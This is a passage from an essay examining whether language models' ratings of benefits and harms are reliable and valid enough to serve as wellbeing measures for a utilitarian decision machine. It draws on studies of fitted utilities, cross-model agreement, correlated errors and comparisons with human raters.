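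Their fitted utilities contain more than a ranking, because the formula also uses how often the model picks each option. But that frequency measures how reliably the model tells two outcomes apart, not how much better one of them is. A model might always choose a ten-minute headache over an eleven-minute one but choose inconsistently between blindness and deafness. The formula would then put the two headaches far apart and the two disabilities close together, although the wrong choice between the disabilities could harm someone far more than an extra minute of headache.

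The fitted utilities in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* look odd if one reads them as amounts of benefit. For the model Kimi K2.5, saving one tarantula had a utility of -2.30, saving two people 1.82 and saving 60 people 2.36. (The researchers set the average to zero, so a negative number doesn't mean the outcome is bad.) If these utilities measured benefit, saving 60 people instead of two would add 0.54, about an eighth of the 4.12 added by saving two people instead of one tarantula.

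Mazeika and colleagues found a similar pattern. The utility of saving N lives often followed a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b, so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. If the curve is ln(N) + 1, saving 100 people in one town scores 5.6, while saving two people in each of four towns scores 1.7 per town, or 6.8 in total. A machine that added up the scores town by town would therefore save the eight people instead of the 100.

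Gambles can help determine the magnitudes further. If a utility function is right about sizes, a gamble with equal chances of two outcomes should have a utility halfway between theirs. Squeezing the scale would keep the outcomes in the same order but generally break this rule. Mazeika and colleagues found that models came closer to the rule as they became more capable. This is the best evidence that fitted utilities contain some information about magnitude. However, it only concerns which gambles a model prefers, and a model that dislikes risk would assign similar utilities to large benefits regardless of how much they helped people.

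Pairwise comparisons also can't locate the zero point, since they reveal only differences. A machine needs a zero point to compare options that affect different numbers of people. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a study in which Ren and colleagues used a technique for finding one while researching models' own apparent wellbeing. In that study, the models' reports about themselves had an average correlation of only 0.47 with their pairwise comparisons, so the two types of question were far from interchangeable.

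*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) provides the evidence on magnitudes that comes closest to a wellbeing rating. Models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. For all nine models trained as assistants, each extra pound changed the rating less than the one before. The ratings followed a curve whose exponent would be 1 if twice the money felt twice as good. The exponent is usually estimated at about 0.88 for people, but it was between 0.01 and 0.37 for these models.

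With the human exponent of 0.88, winning £10 feels 7.6 times as good as winning £1. With 0.37, the top of the models' range, it feels only 2.3 times as good, and with 0.01 there is almost no difference. So even at 0.37, a machine that added up the ratings would give £1 to each of three people rather than £10 to one. With the human exponent, the £10 would score more than twice as high as the three £1 wins combined. The human figure comes from choices between gambles and the models' figures come from ratings, so some of this gap may be due to the type of question rather than a difference between models and people.

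## Whether different models agree

A designer who distrusts one model's ratings may collect ratings from several models. These ratings can differ because the models use the scale differently or because they rank the actions' benefits in a different order.

| Benefit | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week's holiday | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 5 |
| A month's rent | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
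| A hip replacement | 8 | 10 | 6.5 | 8 |

Model B rates every benefit 2 points higher than model A does, and each of model C's ratings is half as far from 5 as A's. Both rank the benefits in the same order as A, so a designer who knew these patterns could convert their ratings to A's scale. Model D's ratings can't be converted this way because it ranks a holiday above a month's rent, and A ranks them the other way round.

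Unless the ratings are converted, these habits can change which total is larger. In A's ratings, one hip replacement scores 8 and a holiday for each of three people scores 6 in total. The holidays have the larger total in B's ratings, 12 to 10, and in C's, 10.5 to 6.5.

Two models valued the same cleaner river at $1,155 and $1,623. A gap on a single item like this could have either cause. To tell the causes apart, researchers need several models to rate the same large set of items.

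### Separating scale use from disagreement

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten openly available models rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale, which produced 74.9 million ratings. They then split every rating into parts:

rating = overall average + shared view of the word + model's offset + model's own view of the word + random error

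The shared view is the part of a word's rating that the models have in common. The offset is how much higher or lower a model rates words in general. The model's own view is any remaining difference that recurs across runs.

Averaged over the scales, rating patterns shared across models accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance, and patterns specific to individual models accounted for 16.9 percent. Offsets and random error made up the other 51 percent. The model-specific patterns accounted for the least variance on pleasantness (4.8 percent) and much more on excitement (22.6 percent) and gender (34.0 percent). Offsets were especially large on the scale for how closely a word relates to morality.

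Pleasantness is the closest of these scales to wellbeing, so the 4.8 percent figure is encouraging. But it is easier to tell that "funeral" is an unpleasant word than to estimate how much postponing a funeral would hurt a widow.

The method also counts some differences in how models use the scale as disagreement. In the table above, models A and C rank the benefits identically and have the same average, so C's offset from A is zero. The equation would treat the whole difference between their ratings as C's own view. Some of the 16.9 percent may come from models like C, whose ratings cover a narrower or wider range of the scale.

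How generously a model rates an item can also depend on whom the item concerns. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer ten questions about how hateful online comments were. They used a statistical model fitted to earlier human ratings to estimate how readily each model flagged a comment as hateful. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. This looks like a simple difference in how the models use the scale, which one correction per model could fix.

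But the size of the correction depended on the group the comment targeted. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 needed a statistically significant adjustment. All nine models were more likely to flag comments about Muslims than their general tendencies would predict, and most were less likely to flag comments about gay people. The baseline came from human raters, so the test can't show whether the models or the raters treated the groups unevenly. Either way, subtracting a fixed amount from each model's ratings wouldn't make them match. If wellbeing ratings behaved like this, a machine that corrected a model's average could still count the same injury differently depending on who suffered it.

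Models from different companies differ in a similar way. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models rated how harmful 1,580 stereotypes were. Google's Gemini and Gemma models rated nearly every category of stereotype as less harmful than people did, while several OpenAI models gave ratings close to people's or slightly higher. For several kinds of social harm in *SHARP*, Claude and Gemini agreed with each other on the order of severity more closely than either did with GPT models.

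### How closely models agree

Newer models can agree with each other more than people do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used 500 short cases selected from the ETHICS test questions. A hundred asked which of two situations was better for the person in it, and the rest concerned everyday wrongs, duties, fairness and character. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 judged every case, and three people from a pool of five judged each one. Any two models gave the same verdict 91 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for any two people. Corrected for chance, the figures were 0.82 and 0.76.

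The models and people often gave different reasons for the same judgment. In one case, someone says they don't have to pay at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the models and all three people rejected this excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the cases about duties, people most often described the excuse as "irrelevant" (38 percent of the time), while the three newest models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. People also cited promise-keeping much more often than the models did.

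Models and people could each choose several moral principles from a list to explain why an everyday act was wrong. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles that two raters both chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Overlap averaged 0.69 between the newest models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between models and people. The models' reasons therefore differed from people's only slightly more than people's reasons differed from each other's, but the newest models agreed with each other much more than people did.

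The reasons the models wrote may not be what produced their verdicts. The study also didn't compare the reasons given for answers about which situation was better, so it can't show whether models and people judge wellbeing on different grounds.

*Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement on how positive or negative scenes are. Forty-two people watched three short films and moved a joystick between -10 and +10 as the mood changed. The researchers dropped the 20% of raters who agreed least with the others and averaged the remaining ratings. Three small, openly available models rated still frames from the films on the same scale.

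The models' ratings matched one another more closely than they matched people's. The average correlation between a model's ratings and the human ratings was 0.43, even after the researchers shifted the ratings in time to allow for people's slower reactions. Two of the models also tended to give higher ratings than people did.

The models probably agreed partly because they were all missing the same information. Each model was shown one frame at a time, without sound or the story so far, while people watched the film. A smiling character who is about to lose a friend would look happy to all three models. When the researchers added descriptions of earlier scenes, the ratings from two of the models often moved closer to people's ratings. If a machine sends five models the same incomplete description of an action, they can also agree because they all lack the same facts.

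### Why agreement is weak evidence

Models can also share errors because they were trained on much the same text. Suppose stories about lottery winners exaggerate how happy the money made them. Two models trained on those stories may both rate a win at +9, but their agreement would not be evidence that the rating is accurate. In the study of words, any mistake that all ten models made would count as part of their agreement.

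A short calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose each of two models picks the worse of two harms correctly 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64 percent of cases and both are wrong in 4 percent. When they agree, they are therefore right 64/68, or 94 percent, of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both are wrong becomes

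0.2² + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.136

and the chance that both are right becomes 0.736. Agreement now means they are right 84 percent of the time, which is barely better than asking one model.

Models tend to make the same mistakes on questions with a known right answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

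Repeating the question may not expose a shared mistake either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models answered hard science questions several times. When they shared a wrong answer, both tended to repeat it. This comparison covered 46 questions, so it is only illustrative.

Shared training text is a plausible cause of agreement between models, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models may also share errors because some questions would mislead any reader.

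### Averaging over several models

Averaging removes only the part of the error that models don't share. Suppose each of k models has an error with standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two models' errors is r. The variance of the sum of the errors is the k separate variances plus a covariance of r × s² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

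[k × s² + k(k − 1) × r × s²] / k² = s²[r + (1 − r)/k]

As k grows, the second term approaches zero, but the first stays at r × s². With s = 1, r = 0.6 and five models, the variance is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, so the standard deviation is 0.82. No number of models could bring it below √0.6, or 0.77. If the errors were independent, five models would bring it down to 0.45.

The formula also leaves out any constant error that all the models share, such as rating everything a point too high, and that error remains in the average.

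Estimates of r vary a lot. The task most like a wellbeing rating comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues, who had 20 models score, from 1 to 10, how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted human scores from the models' scores and found that the differences correlated at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies.

That figure may be too high, because any mistake in the human score appears in every model's measured error and makes their errors look more correlated than they are. If the human's errors and the models' errors were all independent and equally large, the measured correlation between two models' errors would still be 0.5.

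More recent models have shown similar correlations when choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on two sets of such choices, one of them about safety. They also tested ten judges made by giving five small, openly available models two prompts each. Mistakes in the reference answers probably matter less here, because randomly reversing up to a tenth of those answers hardly changed the ten judges' correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the two contradict each other.

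The last two columns of the table apply the formula to each estimate, with one model's standard deviation set to 1.

| Study | Models | Task | Error correlation | Average of five models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Garg and colleagues | 20 models | Résumé scores | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading models | Safety-related replies | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
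| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading models | General replies | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Kohli | Nine models | Pairs of sentences | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten small-model judges | General replies | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Only the résumé study measured errors in numerical scores. The others recorded whether each answer was right or wrong, so their rows are a rough guide for ratings. Nobody seems to have measured r for wellbeing ratings.

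Small models' errors were less like those of leading models, but small models also made more of them. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups' errors. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. A majority vote of this mixed panel was right on 91.5 percent of general replies, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On safety-related replies, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent.

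A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. On one of Kohli's sets of sentences, the majority vote of nine models was right 77.7 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2 percent of the time. On another, the vote beat the best single model by only 0.2 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time. In the test of Colombian law, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

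Those comparisons used the right answers to identify the best model. A designer who has no right answers for wellbeing can't do that, so averaging the models' ratings may still be a sensible precaution against choosing a bad model.

### What disagreement means

If models' disagreements are noise around a common answer, averaging their ratings should bring them closer to people's, and there is some evidence that it does. In StereoTales, the average of all 23 models' ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with people's harm ratings, higher than any single model's. Lei and colleagues had 25 graduate students compare the consequences of errors on 1,500 of the study's questions. As the researchers pooled more models' judgments, the models' ranking moved closer to the students', with a final rank correlation of 0.71.

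But disagreement can also mean that the question has no settled answer. Lei and colleagues attribute the remaining differences partly to missing facts. The harm from a wrong answer depends on whether the user acts on it, what else they know and whether somebody catches the mistake in time, and the judges had to rate it without this information.

Suppose two models rate moving a teenager to a new school at -2 because they assume she will make friends quickly, and two rate it at -8 because they assume she won't. The average, -5, would be the right expected value if she had an even chance of making friends quickly, but the number of models that make an assumption doesn't measure how likely it is to be true. Finding out more about the teenager would be better than averaging. If the ratings then converge, the models disagreed because they lacked that information.

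If the models' ratings don't converge, the models may be weighing the same facts differently, as they seem to do with patients' autonomy in medical dilemmas. Machidon and colleagues point out that some moral disagreement between people is legitimate. This may include disagreement about how much a year of loneliness matters compared with a broken leg. In that case, an average of the ratings is a compromise between views, and it depends on which models the designer included. Adding two more models from a company whose models rate harms as mild would make every harm look milder without adding any new facts.

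A machine can check whether its decision would change if it used another model's ratings. If so, it can ask for more facts or refer the case to a person. This check will miss many errors. In the example of two models that are each right 80 percent of the time, the second model disagrees with 80 percent of the first one's mistakes if their errors are independent, but with only 32 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

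Comparing only models' ratings can miss questions that divide people. In StereoTales, the 23 models' ratings of the typical stereotype varied less than the human raters' did, so a machine that used only the models' ratings would have treated some contested questions as settled.

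## Agreement with human raters

Before comparing a model with people, a researcher needs to know how closely people agree with each other. Without instructions, they may hardly agree at all. In *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025) had 18 people rate how helpful, accurate, relevant and personal the answers were from a health chatbot that Google built for Fitbit users. Without written guidelines, the raters' median agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.05, barely above chance. It was 0.75 with guidelines that defined the terms and gave examples of good and bad answers.

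Training seemed to help too. Raters who had only the guidelines reached a median alpha of 0.22, those who also got written explanations and labelled examples reached 0.32, and those who also took practice tests with immediate feedback reached 0.80. But raters with only the guidelines reached 0.75 in the other comparison, and the difference between the two kinds of training wasn't statistically significant. The training comparison also seems to rest on only 15 values of alpha. Guidelines probably raise agreement a lot, but it's hard to say how much.

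Unlike these raters, the 15 physicians and scientists in a study by Winslow and colleagues judged harm. They had to assume that a user believed the chatbot's answer and acted on it, then rate how severe the resulting harm would be and how likely it was. This task is close to rating wellbeing, and even the experts needed to discuss some of their differences.

Guidelines can also raise agreement by settling the questions on which people differ. If a guideline rates a broken leg at -4, everyone who follows it will give that rating, and so will a model given the same guideline. Their agreement then reflects the opinion of whoever wrote the guideline.

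The size of a correlation also depends on whether a study compares the model with individual people or with their average. Suppose any two people's ratings of a set of actions correlate at 0.25 because a shared opinion accounts for a quarter of the variance in each person's ratings. A model that reproduced the shared opinion perfectly would correlate at √0.25, or 0.5, with each person's ratings. The average of 30 people's ratings would have a reliability of 0.91 by the Spearman-Brown formula, so the same model would correlate at √0.91, or 0.95, with that average. A correlation of 0.5 in one study and 0.95 in another can therefore describe equally good models.

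### Choosing between whole lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that best separates these effects. The researchers showed people and GPT-5.4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time) pairs of short biographies of fictional people and asked of each pair, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

The researchers started from 28 template stories, each three to five paragraphs long, about a person's work, family, hobbies and death. They then varied five details at random:

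- household income, from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the person's occupation
- age at death, from 60 to 90
- the years in which the person lived
- whether the story mentioned hardship at work
- whether it mentioned good health before the final illness

The main analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the US adult population. Each person judged six pairs. Most came back about four weeks later for six more, one of which they had seen before. GPT-5.4 judged the same pairs, each in a separate request, once answering immediately and once reasoning first. The human results were still unpublished at the time, so the model can't have learned them in training.

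| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a random person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with own earlier choice | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Because people chose each side about half the time, each correlation is about equal to the share of cases in which two choices agree minus the share in which they differ. Two people agreed in 61 percent of cases and differed in 39 percent. GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person about 66 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 68 percent when it reasoned. Its choice is therefore a better predictor of which life a person would choose than another person's choice is.

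When people were shown the same pair again, they made the same choice only 74 percent of the time, even though the researchers had already excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair.

### Separating noise from real differences

GPT-5.4 could be a better predictor than another person because its answers are less random, closer to the majority's, or both. Abdel Haq and colleagues separated these explanations in three steps.

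They began with noise. Suppose a person chooses at random with probability ν and otherwise follows a fixed preference. Two answers to the same question are related only if both follow the preference, which happens with probability (1 − ν)². For people, the correlation between the two answers was 0.489, so

ν = 1 − √0.489 = 0.30

People therefore answered as if tossing a coin 30 percent of the time. The same formula gives 9 percent for GPT-5.4 when it answered immediately and 6 percent when it reasoned first.

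If people disagreed only because of noise, two people would agree as often as one person does when asked twice, and the correlation between them would be 0.489. It was only 0.217, so some people must prefer different lives. How much their preferences differ can be estimated from q, the share of people who prefer one of two lives. Two random people's preferences agree with probability q² + (1 − q)² and differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2q − 1)². Noise multiplies this by 0.489, so the average of (2q − 1)² must be 0.217 / 0.489, or 0.44.

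If the split were the same for every pair of lives, it would be 83 to 17. But some pairs are closer than others, so the researchers assumed that the splits follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. They estimate that, on average, 80 percent of people truly prefer one life and 20 percent the other. Because some answers are random, the observed split would be 71 to 29.

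The last step was to compare GPT-5.4 with an imaginary model that always knows which life the majority prefers. The average majority exceeds the minority by 0.59. People's noise multiplies this by 0.70 and GPT-5.4's own noise by 0.91, so a perfect model as noisy as GPT-5.4 would have a correlation of

0.59 × 0.70 × 0.91 = 0.38

with a random person. The actual figure was 0.326, which is 86 percent of the perfect one before rounding. With reasoning, the result is 92 percent.

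Abdel Haq and colleagues describe these percentages as how often GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority's preference. In their calculation, the model guesses in the remaining cases and is right half the time. Apart from noise, it would therefore agree with the majority in about 93 percent of pairs, or 96 percent with reasoning.

Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval around 86 percent runs from about 63 percent to past 100. The data are therefore compatible with a model that correctly identifies the majority's preference in anywhere from less than two-thirds of cases to all of them.

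GPT-5.4 can match a person's preferences more often than another person does just by picking what most people prefer, without understanding anyone in particular. If 80 percent of people prefer one of two lives, two random people agree 68 percent of the time, but the majority's choice matches a random person's preference 80 percent of the time.

### How much a longer life is worth

A utilitarian machine needs a measure of how much better one life is than another. To get one, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how strongly each detail they had varied at random affected the choices, then divided its effect by the effect of income. The result is how much income people would trade for a longer life, for example. Dividing by income also removes the effect of random answers, which weaken both estimates by the same proportion.

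When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it valued longevity about 45 percent more than people did and put about a third less weight on hardship at work, but neither difference was statistically significant. When it reasoned first, it valued longevity more than twice as much as people did, which was a significant difference, and put about 75 percent more weight on hardship at work.

Reasoning made the model better at predicting which life a person would choose but apparently worse at estimating how people trade income against lifespan. If people would give up $1,000 a year for a small increase in lifespan, the reasoning version's choices imply that they would give up about $2,300. A machine that used these estimates to compare a health program with cash payments would favor the health program too often. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning may focus the model on the most striking features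 of a story, while these trade-offs may depend more on intuition.

The researchers also assigned a value to each of the 28 templates as a whole, including its marriages, friendships and careers. The human values accounted for 84 percent of the variation in GPT-5.4's values when it answered immediately and 58 percent when it reasoned. When the human value for a template rose by one unit, the model's rose by 1.00 unit when it answered immediately and 1.28 units when it reasoned, and neither figure differed significantly from 1. These results are better evidence about magnitudes than a ranking would be. The smaller models GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini did less well.

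GPT-5.4's choices also depended on which story came first. When it answered immediately, this bias ran in the opposite direction from people's and was about five times as strong. When it reasoned first, the bias ran in the same direction as people's and was 1.7 times as strong. The researchers varied the order and corrected for it, so the bias shouldn't have distorted the prices.

The task also differs from rating wellbeing. People chose a life for themselves, and they can prefer a life for reasons other than how well it would go for them. The prices are in income, and the same income doesn't benefit everyone equally. And a whole life contains far more than the effect of a single action, such as cancelling a shift.

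### Ranking mistakes by severity

Judging how much harm a wrong answer could do is closer to rating single actions. Lei and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.71 between models' and graduate students' judgments of this harm. They calculated the correlation from pooled judgments, with three students judging each of 1,500 groups of four questions.

Individual students often disagreed about the same mistake. Pooling more students' judgments brought the students' ranking closer to the models', as pooling more models' judgments had also done. This suggests that some of the disagreement was individual variation around an order that both groups partly share. Comparing one student with one model would have made the two groups look further apart than they are.

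The correlation of 0.71 could have come entirely from obvious differences between broad categories, such as mistakes about medicine doing more harm than mistakes in algebra exercises. To check this, Lei and colleagues sorted the questions into 38 groups by source and by whether they had a definite answer. They then shuffled the models' scores within each group, which keeps the differences between groups but removes any agreement about individual questions. In 9,999 shuffles, the correlation never reached 0.71. Models and students must therefore have agreed to some extent about questions from the same source, though the test doesn't measure how closely.

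The agreement also covers only the order of the harms. The study used an exponential formula to turn its scores into amounts of harm, with the median mistake set at 2. The results ranged from 0.07 to 105, so the gravest mistake counted nearly 1,500 times as much as the mildest. A different formula could have made the gravest count only ten times as much as the mildest, and the correlation with the students would still have been 0.71.

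### A correlation of 0.95

The best-known result on agreement with people comes from moral ratings. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously hurting someone. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, and some researchers took this as a sign that models could replace human participants in certain studies.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested how far that agreement extends. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words, or even a single letter. Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered scenarios from -4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million human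 responses from psychology experiments.

| Rater | Average change in rating | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

In one scenario, somebody cuts off a village elder's beard "to shame him". Changing "shame" to "shave" raised people's average rating from -2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o mini's only from -3.90 to -3.82. Another scenario describes a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. Changing "wrongfully" to "rightfully" lowered people's average from 2.60 to -1.35, but GPT-4o mini's only from 3.86 to 3.81.

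Here the models often gave the same answers even when the facts changed. The rewording tests described earlier kept the facts the same, so a reliable model's answers shouldn't have changed. But a model could pass such a test of parallel-forms reliability partly because it overlooks small changes of any kind.

Chance in the human averages doesn't explain the drop in correlation, because about half of the participants rated each version, which makes the averages accurate to within a few tenths of a point. But people may have overlooked some changes too. They gave helping a man in a wheelchair across a busy intersection an average of 3.32, and helping him "into" the intersection still got a favorable 1.76.

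All four models are old, and none reasoned before answering, so newer models would probably notice most of these changes. The study's more lasting lesson is that the correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios are less impressive than they look.

All 30 original scenarios were clearly good or clearly bad. People's average ratings were positive for 16 scenarios and negative for 14, and always at least 1.9 points from zero. Suppose a rater gave +4 to every good act and -4 to every bad one. The correlation between this rater and people, calculated from the averages that Schröder and colleagues published, would be 0.99. A correlation that high shows that the models could tell good acts from bad ones, but it's no evidence that they could tell a terrible act from a slightly bad one.

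GPT-4o mini distinguished little between more and less serious bad acts. People rated shaking a crying baby so hard that it suffered brain damage at -3.49, and copying a classmate's answers in an exam at -2.24. GPT-4o mini rated them at -4.00 and -3.80, a gap of 0.20 points compared with 1.25 for people. Its ratings were also more extreme overall, averaging 3.69 for the good acts and -3.86 for the bad ones, compared with 2.99 and -2.75 for people.

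Even if a model matched people perfectly, its ratings wouldn't be suitable for adding. The average human ratings for two students who copy exam answers add up to -4.48, which is worse than the rating for one brain-damaged baby. People who use a short scale to judge how wrong something is don't expect anyone to add up the results. A designer who wants ratings that can be added has to ask people for such ratings, then check whether the model matches them.

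### Differences in level and spread

A larger study also found high correlation but poor agreement. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people on 60 good, bad and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts more favorably than people did, and bad acts more harshly.

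The models also used few distinct numbers. One gave only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the average human ratings took 57 different values. Averaging explains part of this difference, because an average over hundreds of people is rarely a round number even if everyone answers in whole numbers. Averaging many runs of a model would also produce more distinct values. Still, the models gave the same score to situations that people rated very differently.

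If a model exaggerates its ratings in a consistent way, a designer can correct them with a formula. But no formula can separate situations that got the same score, such as benefits that all got the highest rating. Separating them requires new information, such as the model's probabilities for each possible score or a direct comparison of the situations.

Ratings of feelings show a milder version of this pattern. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* reports that GPT-4o's ratings of images correlated with people's at 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.81 for how calm or excited the images made them feel. Across five models, agreement was best for happiness (0.86 to 0.91) and worst for excitement (0.59 to 0.81). The happiness results are encouraging because happiness is closer to wellbeing than excitement is. But these are again correlations with average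 human ratings, and they concern single words and images, not the effects of actions.

In that study, twenty runs of a model unsurprisingly varied less than different people's ratings. The runs differed only by random error, while people differ because the same picture affects them differently. Raising the temperature would make the runs vary more, but only by adding noise that wouldn't represent anybody's feelings.

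### What the average person hides

A language model's ratings can vary little even when people disagree widely. For a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners, people's ratings averaged -1.35 on a scale from -4 to 4, with a standard deviation of 2.93, so many people must have been far from the average. GPT-4o mini's ten ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07 and gave no sign of this disagreement.

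A utilitarian machine doesn't always need information about such divisions. Suppose a town of 100 people is considering a fireworks display. It would be worth +2 to each of the 80 people who enjoy fireworks and −9 to each of the 20 who find them terrifying. The total is 160 − 180 = −20, so the town should cancel. A machine given only the correct average rating, −0.2, could multiply it by 100 people to get the same total and make the right decision.

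But if the model gives a typical person's rating, the machine gets +2 for each of 100 people, for a total of +200, and the display goes ahead. The life-story study suggests this is a real danger, because GPT-5.4 mostly chose the life that the majority preferred. If people split 80 to 20 over a pair of lives, a model that reflected the split would choose the less popular life in a fifth of its runs, and two runs would agree only 68 percent of the time. GPT-5.4's repeated choices agreed about 92 percent of the time when it answered immediately. High test-retest reliability can therefore be a sign that the model is leaving out the minority.

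A designer can avoid this by asking the model how people's reactions would divide, for instance what share of people would enjoy the fireworks and how strongly the others would dislike them. The machine can then calculate the average. This only helps if the model's estimates of the shares are accurate, which a study comparing its single rating with people's average doesn't test.

Even the correct average gives the wrong total when the people affected aren't typical. If the display takes place beside a home for 100 traumatized veterans, all of whom would rate it at -9, the true total is -900. The town's average of -0.2 would again give -20, so the machine needs a rating for these veterans in particular.

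In the life-story study, giving the model information about each participant didn't make it meaningfully better at identifying their preferences. Abdel Haq and colleagues first gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In a further test, they added the person's answers to eight questions about matters such as money, risk and the importance of a long life. The researchers suggest that much training text gives little information about its writer, so models may not learn how preferences vary with personal characteristics.

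That result may not apply to facts that bear directly on a harm. A person's age and marital status are little help in predicting which of two fictional lives they would choose, but a history of combat trauma helps a lot in predicting how they would react to explosions. A designer should still test whether such facts make a model's ratings more accurate, because they can change the ratings without improving them.

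The errors can also depend on the country. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western nations and underestimated those of people elsewhere. Wellbeing ratings could have a similar bias, though the study was about moral concerns.

Comparing a model's ratings with the average of all raters is a poor way to detect such errors. Suppose a group makes up 5 percent of the raters, and the model's ratings are 4 points too high for its members but correct for everyone else. The error in the overall average is only 0.2 points, which few studies would detect. To find the 4-point error, researchers have to recruit enough people from the group and compare the model's ratings with theirs separately.

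## Whether the number measures wellbeing or something else

A model's ratings can be reliable, staying the same across runs, wordings and scales, but not valid, because they measure something other than wellbeing. Suppose a model asked to rate wellbeing instead rates how right or wrong each action is. Its ratings could be very consistent, and they could also look accurate, because the actions that hurt people most are often wrong as well. If harm and wrongness correlate at 0.9 across the test actions, ratings that measure wrongness perfectly will also correlate at 0.9 with harm.

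A model whose overall judgments match people's may still be measuring something different. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), most models, like people, judged whistleblowers more favorably than employees who kept silent. But the models rated the employees' helpful motives 1.13 points higher than people did, and their competitive motives 1.07 points lower.

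Ratings that measure something other than wellbeing are a particular problem for a utilitarian machine, which is supposed to work out what is right from the effects on people. If the ratings already include a judgment of what is right, the machine will count breaking a moral rule as bad in itself, while utilitarianism counts only the effects of breaking it. For example, breaking a promise that everyone had forgotten would lower the machine's total once for each person who had received the promise.

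### A kind lie and an honest remark

To tell wellbeing ratings from moral ratings, a researcher needs actions that are good for someone but morally doubtful, or the reverse. One example is white lies, which benefit the person who hears them. *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (2015) notes that the philosopher Immanuel Kant condemned even these lies, regardless of their benefits.

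A story about a kind lie can be a poor test of whether a rating measures wellbeing or moral disapproval. In one from *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), someone tells a close friend that a mediocre creative project is excellent and encourages the friend to pursue it. The friend may waste years on it, so a low wellbeing rating could reflect either disapproval of the lie or a sensible forecast of its effect on the friend.

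A better test fixes what happens afterwards:

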